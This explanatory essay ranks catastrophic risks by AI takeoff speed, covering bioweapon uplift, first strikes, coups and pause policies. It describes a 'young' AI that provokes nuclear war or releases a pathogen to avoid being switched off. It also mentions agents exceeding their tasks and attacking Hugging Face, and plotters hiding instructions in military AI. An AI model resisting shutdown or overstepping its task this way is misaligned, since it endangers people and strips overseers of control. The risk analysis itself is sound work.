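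The null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The combined estimate is more informative because it makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely for these models and users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners mostly lacked practical skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

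AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two results that AI may add substantially more to digital analysis than to physical laboratory work.

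Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and people may have become better at using them. But the participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. Developers have since reported more worrying findings. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group can hire people who already have the practical skills.

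### The conjecture of nanotechnology

Some forecasts of extreme new weapons rely on atomically precise manufacturing, a conjectured technology that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. The American engineer Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, set out the idea in *Nanosystems* (1992). MacAskill and Moorhouse take it seriously because living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. They think factories using this technology could in principle make medicines and computer chips, but also weapons, including self-copying machines with no natural predators.

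Cells contain working molecular machines, but this doesn't prove that anyone could build a general-purpose factory out of such machines. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 that machines could not control chemical reactions in the way Drexler's plan required. Even if Drexler is right, the technology might not matter early in a takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that it will arrive late and says that preparing for it now has limited value. AI could build it within weeks only if the work required very few experiments.

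### How a short lead could become decisive

Accelerating growth could widen the gap between two countries, just as it could between two laboratories a few months apart. In a hypothetical example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the leading country's economy goes from 2.7 times the size of its rival's to about 150 times in two periods.

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But the leader would have to turn better software into usable power before its rivals caught up. If it needs two years to build a new weapon, and a rival starts on the same one four months later, the leader has it to itself for only four months. That might be long enough to defeat a country without nuclear weapons, but probably not one with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines, unless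 the leader could also stop the missiles.

Missile defence is a particular worry because a country with a nearly perfect shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. A rival might attack before the shield was finished, even if the builder meant it only for protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar danger when one great power is about to overtake another, since the leader may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

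AI itself could become the reason for a first strike. Chan and colleagues, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, say that the prospect of a decisive lead could encourage rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. One limited form of such action would be sabotaging the data centres where the leader trains its AI. Suppose a government thinks that sabotage carries a 10% risk of a disastrous war, and that doing nothing carries a 5% risk of ending up at its rival's mercy. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it waits. But if rapid AI progress raises the risk of doing nothing to 30%, sabotage looks safer.

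A faster takeoff makes the lead grow sooner and leaves less time to check whether the fear is justified. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the American government had had only twenty-four hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". But a takeoff of a few months might be over before a rival knew it had begun. One lasting several years would give rivals more time to talk but also more time to plan an attack.

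### Seizing power from within

AI could also help a small group take over its own country, the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who cite it, point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did those jobs and always obeyed, a leader could do without most of them.

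The plotters might already be in government, or they might work for the company that built the military's AI and have put hidden instructions in it. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access to the most capable systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Making AI more obedient wouldn't help, because the plotters could be the ones giving the orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this danger probably comes before the danger of misaligned AI taking power, since a takeover is easier when AI helps people who already have some power.

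In a fast takeoff, the usual checks on power might not have time to work. Court cases can take years, and a ten-month takeoff could begin and end between two elections. Only a few people inside a company might know what its newest model could do.

However, today's armies and police forces consist mainly of people. Unless coup plotters could build their own robot force, they would have to wait until a government had automated much of its army and police, which would probably take years. A slow takeoff leaves time for that automation, but it also gives legislatures and voters a chance to set rules while soldiers can still refuse orders. They might not get another chance after a successful coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal indefinitely by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies.

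### Would rivals and defenders catch up?

One reply is that new capabilities don't stay exclusive for long. Chan and colleagues say that the spread of these capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, which found that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is small at today's pace, but it would matter much more if progress accelerated. AI might help the followers catch up sooner, but the leader could make copying harder by not releasing its best models.

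The spread of capabilities is also dangerous because it gives more people access to models that could help them make biological weapons. If capabilities take four months to spread, a rival government can still compete, but four months is far too short to stockpile protective equipment or vaccinate a population.

Another reply is that AI may help defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues say that better AI could make the world more stable in fields where defence has the advantage. Software may be one such field, because a program has a limited number of flaws and its developer can search for them before attackers see it. But a missile shield is also a defence, and a country that had the only one could threaten everyone else. Gains in defence are more likely to keep the peace if rivals make them at about the same time. That is harder in a fast takeoff, because the leader's advantage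 keeps growing.

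## Which threat dominates at each speed?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state risks, which build up over time, and step risks, which the world runs once. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, and so is nuclear war while rival countries keep nuclear weapons. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

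He suggests that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is over within hours or days. If it takes years, the distinction is less clear, because people would live alongside AI they could only partly control, and each year would carry some risk. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no single moment of transition.

New weapons are also hard to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats synthetic biology as a step risk, because the danger arrives with the technology. But the danger lasts until people have a defence, and the longer that takes, the greater the total risk.

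### Which technology comes first?

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that it matters which dangerous technology arrives first. A superintelligence could help prevent people from using nanotechnology in war or terrorism, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. If superintelligence comes first, the world may have to survive only one dangerous transition, rather than the two it would face if nanotechnology came first. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care.

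Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk. If a safe superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10% when superintelligence arrives first and 14.5% when nanotechnology does. But if nanotechnology arrives first, people also have longer to prepare for superintelligence. If the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence to 4%, the total falls to 8.8%, and it is safer for nanotechnology to arrive first.

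Bostrom himself objected in 2014 that the case for hurrying assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. He expected the risk to fall over several decades as researchers worked on controlling it. The best timing also depends partly on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

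The speed of takeoff affects the order in which threats arrive. In a fast takeoff, AI could far surpass human ability before anyone had built the factories that many new weapons need. In a slow one, people would have years to design pathogens and drones using AI not much better than today's, and the world would face those dangers before superintelligence could help with them.

Even in a fast takeoff, some harm could come before superintelligence. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI could overwhelm existing institutions without surpassing human experts, leaving people without those institutions when they have to deal with superintelligence. It expects thousands of years' worth of economic change in a couple of months. That pace is hard to believe, because factories take years to build and the commentary itself says a shortage of capital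 would limit growth. The point about order still holds at a slower pace, though, because a government that has just lost control of its economy is in a poor position to supervise an AI laboratory.

The benefit of getting superintelligence first also depends on who controls it. If nobody does, it might end the threat of nuclear war only by taking control of the future away from humans. If one government controls it, that government could use it to stop terrorists from making pathogens but still alarm its rivals enough to start a war.

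### A comparison with invented numbers

All the figures below, for takeoffs of 1, 10 and 50 years, are invented to show how the ranking of threats can change. They are not estimates of the real risks.

Existing threats, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, cause a global catastrophe at a rate of 0.2% a year. The rate for misuse of new weapons is 1% a year, but only until defences catch up, which takes half a year in the shortest takeoff, 4 years in the middle one and 15 years in the longest. For a constant yearly rate r, the chance of a catastrophe within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Loss of control is a one-off risk, which falls from 20% in the shortest takeoff to 8% in the middle one and 4% in the longest, because longer takeoffs leave more time for safety research.

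| Threat | 1-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff | 50-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing threats | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Misuse | 0.5% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Loss of control, if time doesn't help | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the risk of loss of control falls with extra time, loss of control is the dominant threat in the first two takeoffs and misuse is in the third. If extra time doesn't make AI safer, loss of control dominates in all three. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much the risk of loss of control falls with time.

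In this example, it takes much less safety progress to put misuse ahead in a fifty-year takeoff than in a ten-year one. Over fifty years, misuse leads once the risk of losing control falls from the original 20% to below 13.9%, a cut of about 30%. Over ten years, the risk would have to fall below 3.9%, a cut of about 80%.

Nobody has measured how quickly the real risk falls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that pace, a 20% risk would halve in ten years and disappear well before fifty. Even a fall of an eighth of a point a year would make misuse the larger threat in the longest takeoff.

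The guess is very uncertain, as its author says, and it concerns years spent waiting for superintelligence. Years during a takeoff may be worth more, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. They may be worth less if people have already handed most of the safety work to AI and can't tell whether the AI is doing it well.

The misuse figure for the one-year takeoff is also optimistic, because it assumes that defences speed up along with everything else. If AI instead speeds up only invention, as in the earlier example of weapons and defences, the yearly risk rises to 10% and each defence takes 3.2 years. The probability of a catastrophe from misuse is then about 27%, higher than for loss of control. Most of that risk would come after the takeoff ended, so the result also assumes either that far superhuman AI doesn't quickly provide a defence or that people fail to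 use it.

The table also counts risk only until each takeoff ends. A world that got through a one-year takeoff would still have nuclear weapons in the second year, unless someone used the AI to make them harmless or persuade countries to give them up. If existing threats continue at 0.2% a year whatever AI does, their total risk over a fixed fifty-year period is 9.5% at every takeoff speed. That is more than the 8% risk of losing control in the ten-year takeoff, so existing threats would be the larger risk in that case. The original table gives a different answer because it is implicitly based on Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would end existing threats.

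### Ord's estimates

The best-known published ranking comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, by which he means human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. These are his figures for the main dangers:

| Danger | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
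| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds up engineered pandemics and the two rows below them and gets about 8%, close to the figure for AI. So even on Ord's numbers, AI is the largest single danger but only slightly larger than the other new technologies combined.

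The estimates are judgements, and Ord says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. AI could therefore be as low as 3% and engineered pandemics as high as 10%, which would reverse their order. Even if the estimate for nuclear war is three times too low, its risk would be 0.3%, still below either of them.

Nuclear war ranks so low partly because Ord counts only existential catastrophes. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt. On his narrower measure, the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.15% over fifty years, which would put them last in every column of the invented comparison. People who agree on how likely a nuclear war is can therefore still disagree about whether it belongs near the top of the list.

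His figures cover a whole century, so they don't separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. A figure of 1 in 10 for AI could be an average of, say, 16% for a fast takeoff and 4% for a slow one, if the two were equally likely, or it could be 10% for both.

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) argues that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since 2020. Global emissions are heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, and the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has been narrowed from 1.5°C to 4.5°C down to 2.5°C to 4°C. The new range excludes some of the best outcomes as well as some of the worst, but the worst ones carried most of the existential risk.

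He thinks nuclear risk has risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026 with no replacement in sight. He had rated the existential risk low partly because there is no known way for a war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, which would be less reassuring if arsenals grew.

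For pandemics, the changes are mixed. Covid exposed weak institutions, and spending on defence against the next pandemic stayed low afterwards. But several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected the first to take at least two. Ord is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water, because both work against engineered diseases as well as natural ones. Language models could raise the risk by enabling more people to make a pathogen. Very few people want to, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does.

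On AI itself, Ord was encouraged that language models learn a great deal about human values from what people write, and that they are not agents unless someone makes them so. He worried that the world's largest companies had joined the race to build advanced AI. His worry has held up better than his encouragement, since developers have turned language models into agents on a large scale, including the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face.

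### Different catastrophes at different stages

A ranking of dangers for a whole century does not show the order in which they might come. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful AI is at the time and by who or what causes them. They consider only catastrophes that would end civilisation or the human species.

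"Narrow" AI is superhuman in a few fields at most. At this stage people are the main danger. A terrorist might use AI to design many pathogens and release them together, or a failure in an automated warning system might start a nuclear war. "Young" AI is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself. It could be dangerous because it is in a hurry, since its owners might switch it off or a rival AI might overtake it. With little time to develop subtle methods, it might provoke a nuclear war or release a simple pathogen to stop its opponents. "Mature" AI already controls the world, and the danger is that it pursues the wrong goal or breaks down while everyone depends on it.

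Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power. A fast takeoff would shorten this period but leave little time to prepare, while a slow one would leave more time but might extend the period for decades. Throughout it, AI systems would be able to do great harm but not yet able to protect anyone from it.

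They give no probabilities and leave estimating them to later work. So when they say that different catastrophes "dominate" at each stage, they are sorting scenarios by stage, and this can't show whether the worst danger of one stage is larger than the worst of another. The classification is useful mainly because it includes dangers that a list headed "unaligned AI" would miss, such as AI never becoming powerful enough to control the spread of dangerous biotechnology.

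They also argue that the number of AI projects may matter more than the length of the takeoff. They guess that about a hundred teams would reach human-level AI within two years of one another, typically seven days apart. No team could then get far ahead, and the main danger might be a war between several AIs. The guess of a hundred teams looks too high now that leading models cost so much to train. With five serious competitors over the same two years, the typical gap would be about five months, which could be a decisive lead in a fast takeoff.

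The Center on Long-Term Risk essay similarly suggests that the length of takeoff may matter less than whether a few developers or society as a whole controls the result. Several AI systems of similar ability could keep one another in check, at least for a while. A large lead makes it possible to seize power, but whoever holds it may not try. The essay notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union.

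### A likely order for each speed

Together, these arguments suggest the following order. It is a judgement, because nobody has observed a takeoff.

| Takeoff | Probably the largest threat | Other leading threats |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (up to 1 year) | Loss of control | Seizure of power, war over the AI lead |
| Moderate (1 to 10 years) | Loss of control, by a smaller margin | Engineered pandemics, war between great powers, concentrated power |
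| Slow (more than 10 years) | Misuse, above all engineered pandemics | Nuclear war, gradual loss of control |
| None | Engineered pandemics or nuclear war | Concentrated power |

In a fast takeoff, older dangers have very little time to do harm. A year adds almost nothing to the risk from climate change and only one year's share of the ordinary risk of nuclear war. Loss of control is the main threat because people would have so little time to find and correct mistakes. There is evidence for part of this, since AI agents have gone beyond their tasks and their developer took days to find out. It is an inference that far more capable systems would resist correction and succeed. It is also an inference that a rival would attack to stop the leader, although fear of a growing rival has contributed to wars before.

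Threats are hardest to rank in a moderate takeoff. Ten years is long enough to build new industries and to fit in the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. People might have to deal with new weapons while still learning how to control the AI that helped invent them. Loss of control stays at the top of the table mainly because ten years may not be long enough to reduce the risk very far. Someone who thinks safety research is going well could reasonably put engineered pandemics or war first.

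In a slow takeoff, people have decades to misuse AI. The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI would help them make biological weapons, so the forecast that misuse will be the dominant threat depends on future AI being more helpful in the laboratory, or on skilled groups using it.

Nuclear war has the longest record of any human-made threat on the list, but that record only loosely constrains estimates of its yearly risk. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have avoided a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of avoiding one for that long is about 86% if the risk is 0.2% a year, and still about 21% if it is 2% a year. The record makes a yearly risk of 5% or more hard to believe, but the risk could still be low enough to put nuclear war near the bottom of the list or high enough to put it at the top.

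Climate change becomes more damaging over decades, so it matters most if takeoff is slow or never happens. The evidence that the world is warming is far stronger than the evidence for any forecast about superintelligence. Even so, a climate catastrophe severe enough to belong in the table is less likely than it seemed a decade ago. Climate change may do more harm by raising the risk of food shortages and wars than by causing a global catastrophe on its own.

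Loss of control remains a threat in a slow takeoff. If the final transition carries the 4% risk from the invented comparison, and living with powerful and imperfectly controlled AI adds another 0.3% a year, the total risk of losing control over fifty years is about 17%, which is again higher than the risk from misuse.

Without a takeoff, AI never gets far beyond human ability, so people can't count on a superintelligence to control dangerous biotechnology. Attackers would still have AI at least as good as today's. Bostrom thought the danger in such a world was fairly low, and wrote that an existential catastrophe within a decade would have been very unlikely if technology had stopped advancing in 2014. But without a takeoff, technology other than AI would keep advancing.

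*Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on his book, challenges this low estimate with the "Great Filter", a name for whatever prevents most planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If the filter is still ahead of us, runaway AI is unlikely to be the filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space, and we might expect to see signs of it. Some other danger would then be much larger than it looks. But the filter may equally be behind us, for instance if life almost never begins, so the argument gives only weak support for ranking the older dangers higher.

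### Why the risks don't simply add up

The three risks in the fifty-year column of the comparison (existing threats, misuse and the reduced risk of losing control) add up to 27.4%. This sum counts some futures twice, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 25.2% if the threats were independent. They are not independent, which is a bigger problem than this small difference.

One threat can cause another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. War could also make AI more dangerous, since a government that is losing has a strong reason to use a system before it finishes testing it. The separate figures for war and loss of control would both be too low if their authors assumed the rest of the world stayed calm.

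A measure against one threat can increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will deter countries from aggressive bids to dominate AI, but a misjudged act of sabotage could start the war the policy was supposed to prevent. By contrast, clean indoor air protects people from a natural pandemic, a terrorist's pathogen and one released by an escaped AI.

A catastrophe that people survive could change the speed of takeoff. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories might turn a moderate takeoff into a slow one. The survivors would have more time to make AI safe, but they would probably have weaker governments and less trust between countries.

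These connections make it unclear how to count some catastrophes. If a young AI provokes a nuclear war to escape its owners, Turchin and Denkenberger count it as an AI catastrophe, but someone listing the causes of nuclear war would count it there. Suppose rivalry over AI triples the yearly risk from existing threats during a ten-year takeoff. The total risk from those threats over the ten years rises from 2.0% to 5.8%, almost all of it from war. The extra 3.8 points count toward nuclear war if threats are ranked by weapon and toward AI if they are ranked by cause, but an agreement that ended the rivalry would remove them either way.

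## Is a slower pace safer, and can people choose it?

If developers spread a one-year takeoff over three years, safety researchers would have three times as long to study each system. Legislatures could pass laws that weren't already out of date, and countries could stockpile protective equipment before AI made dangerous pathogens easier to design. But if nobody used the extra two years to test models or build up stocks, the slower pace would only postpone the danger.

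In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control of the AI. Gan then asks whether a developer could keep the risk below roughly 1% a month without reaching any milestone more than a year late.

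By the end of the rise, the monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. In Gan's central case, that takes about 17 of the 30 months available if the developer devotes all its compute to safety. If safety research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, which is too long. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan fitted his central value to forecasters' judgements.

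### What delay costs

A delay leaves the world exposed to its existing dangers for longer. At the invented rate of 0.2% a year used earlier, a one-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing control from 20% to 19.7%. A fifty-year delay would add almost ten points. This objection is therefore weak against a short pause but becomes serious for a permanent ban.

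A developer that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A single company that stopped would probably have less time, since its closest competitors may be in the same country.

The last objection is that compute keeps accumulating during a pause, which makes the later jump larger. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. If a developer stopped capability research for a year and then resumed it with half of the developer's compute, the same share as before, the 18-month rise would take only about 11 months. AI would reach the end of that rise about five months later than without the pause, and people would have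 less time with each system along the way.

Gan's own plan avoids this. The developer works only on safety at first, then repeats the original path of development at its original speed. After a one-year pause, repeating that path takes an eighth of the developer's compute instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. One version of the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The limit also has to stay in force after the pause ends, when the developer will have the most to gain from breaking it.

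### Growth that makes the world safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general argument against slowing down. They first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. If it does eventually fall, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels. For example, a stretch of progress that takes 50 years at a risk of 0.2% a year carries a total risk of 9.5%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%.

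They also give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In one illustrative run, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the 65% chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on accelerating every technology equally, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, while policies and protective tools improve at a fixed pace. Civilisation may then survive if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too fast. AI could be like this, because courts, treaties and vaccine factories won't speed up just because AI research does.

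The effect of speed also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk from development as proportional to its speed raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. For automated AI research, the power is probably above 1, since faster progress leaves less time to check each system, though nobody has estimated it. A government that tightened its safety rules as progress sped up could offset some or all of the extra risk.

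In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technology, but it is much less relevant to slowing AI research while work on vaccines continues.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should stop using a technology that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his basic model (summarised by Princeton's Markus Academy lecture series, 2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI, and each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction.

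How much risk people should accept for faster growth from AI depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones (2025) presents a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If they are more averse to risk, the limit drops to around 2%. In a standard version of that second case, a single doubling of consumption brings half the benefit of unlimited wealth, so further growth adds little to justify the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same pattern in another model, where even much faster growth hardly raises the risk that people should accept if they are fairly averse to risk.

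In Jones's model, the choice is whether to stop, and the pace doesn't affect the total risk. In Houlden's extension of the model (2024), a pause can make AI safer. The original calculations for the extension contained an error, and results from the corrected code show that some pausing is best in certain cases. Bostrom, summarizing Jones, notes that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen lives by greatly reducing deaths from other causes.

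### Bostrom's patient

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

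People could also wait for a safer operation. His formula for the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

best delay = ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)] / s

Here p is the risk if people launch today and s is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (2.5%) and m₁ after it (0.07%). For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays:

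| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If the research is slow, waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents, and if it is very fast, the work is finished soon and a short delay is enough.

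The 2.5% figure overstates the loss of life from a short wait. Bostrom gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which treats a child and a ninety-year-old as equally likely to die this year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the delay in the second row from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if people's ageing during the wait is included.

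The assumption that only people alive today count has an even larger effect. If the aim were humanity's survival, and other dangers carried an existential risk of about 8% a century, close to Ord's total for the main new technologies other than AI, the best delay in the second row would be about 31 years. This assumes that safety would keep improving at the same rate and that superintelligence would end the other dangers. In a note on the paper, Bostrom says that he left out this perspective and that it would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

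Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more cautious. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so he would hurry to that point and then pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely. But the pause would come when a company's lead was most valuable and when the AI might already be able to improve itself quickly. The company could pause only while its lead lasted, which he puts at a few months.

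Governments could make the pause longer, but Bostrom lists many ways this could backfire. A military exemption might move the work into secret weapons programmes, the enforcement system might become a tool of repression, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are.

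### Slowing one thing and speeding up another

People could avoid some of these drawbacks by slowing only automated AI research. Doctors and engineers could keep using existing models, and developers could keep selling them.

Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would let developers use only models at least nine months old for their own research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so the research model would be two doublings behind the newest one. If progress became ten times as fast, it would be twenty doublings behind. The rule would therefore hold developers back only a little now, but much more if an intelligence explosion began. In Ord's terms, it would stop the rounds of improvement from getting shorter than nine months.

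Another approach is to speed up protection without slowing anything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as directing effort towards goals other than faster science. Some protections work however many dangerous experiments are going on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing waste water for new diseases. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be in every laboratory. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments fund such work through prizes, tax incentives, compute grants and promises to buy a product once it exists.

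A country can build protections against AI's dangers without an international agreement and without giving up its lead, which makes this the easiest policy to defend. It helps most against pathogens and cyberattacks. The main protection against loss of control is safety research, which needs chips that are also used for capability research and for serving customers. Gan considers a rule that would move chips from serving customers to safety research, without reducing the number used for capability research. Customers would have less computing power, but the rule would not delay the arrival of AI.

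### Stopping while people are still involved

People in a human-assisted loop still buy the chips, approve the experiments and start the training runs, so they can stop it. Today many research projects stall if people stay at home. Once AI does the research on its own, stopping it requires someone to make that decision and be able to enforce it.

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could pause parts of their work. OpenAI said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was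 confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to start again. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry. Each company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

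The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 responded to this problem. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,200, all employees of leading AI companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

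According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

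Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan's summary, he argues that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two. ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that several AI leaders joined the call to slow down. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would show outsiders what was happening, but neither company promised a particular speed.

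### What governments have done

The US government has restricted particular models while rejecting a general slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. These restrictions were binding, but they governed the use of finished models, so a developer could obey them and still use its newest model to build the next one.

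In late September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

| Measure | What it requires |
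|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing; it is a request to the US government |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators |
| Company pauses | Each company sets its own terms and can end the pause |
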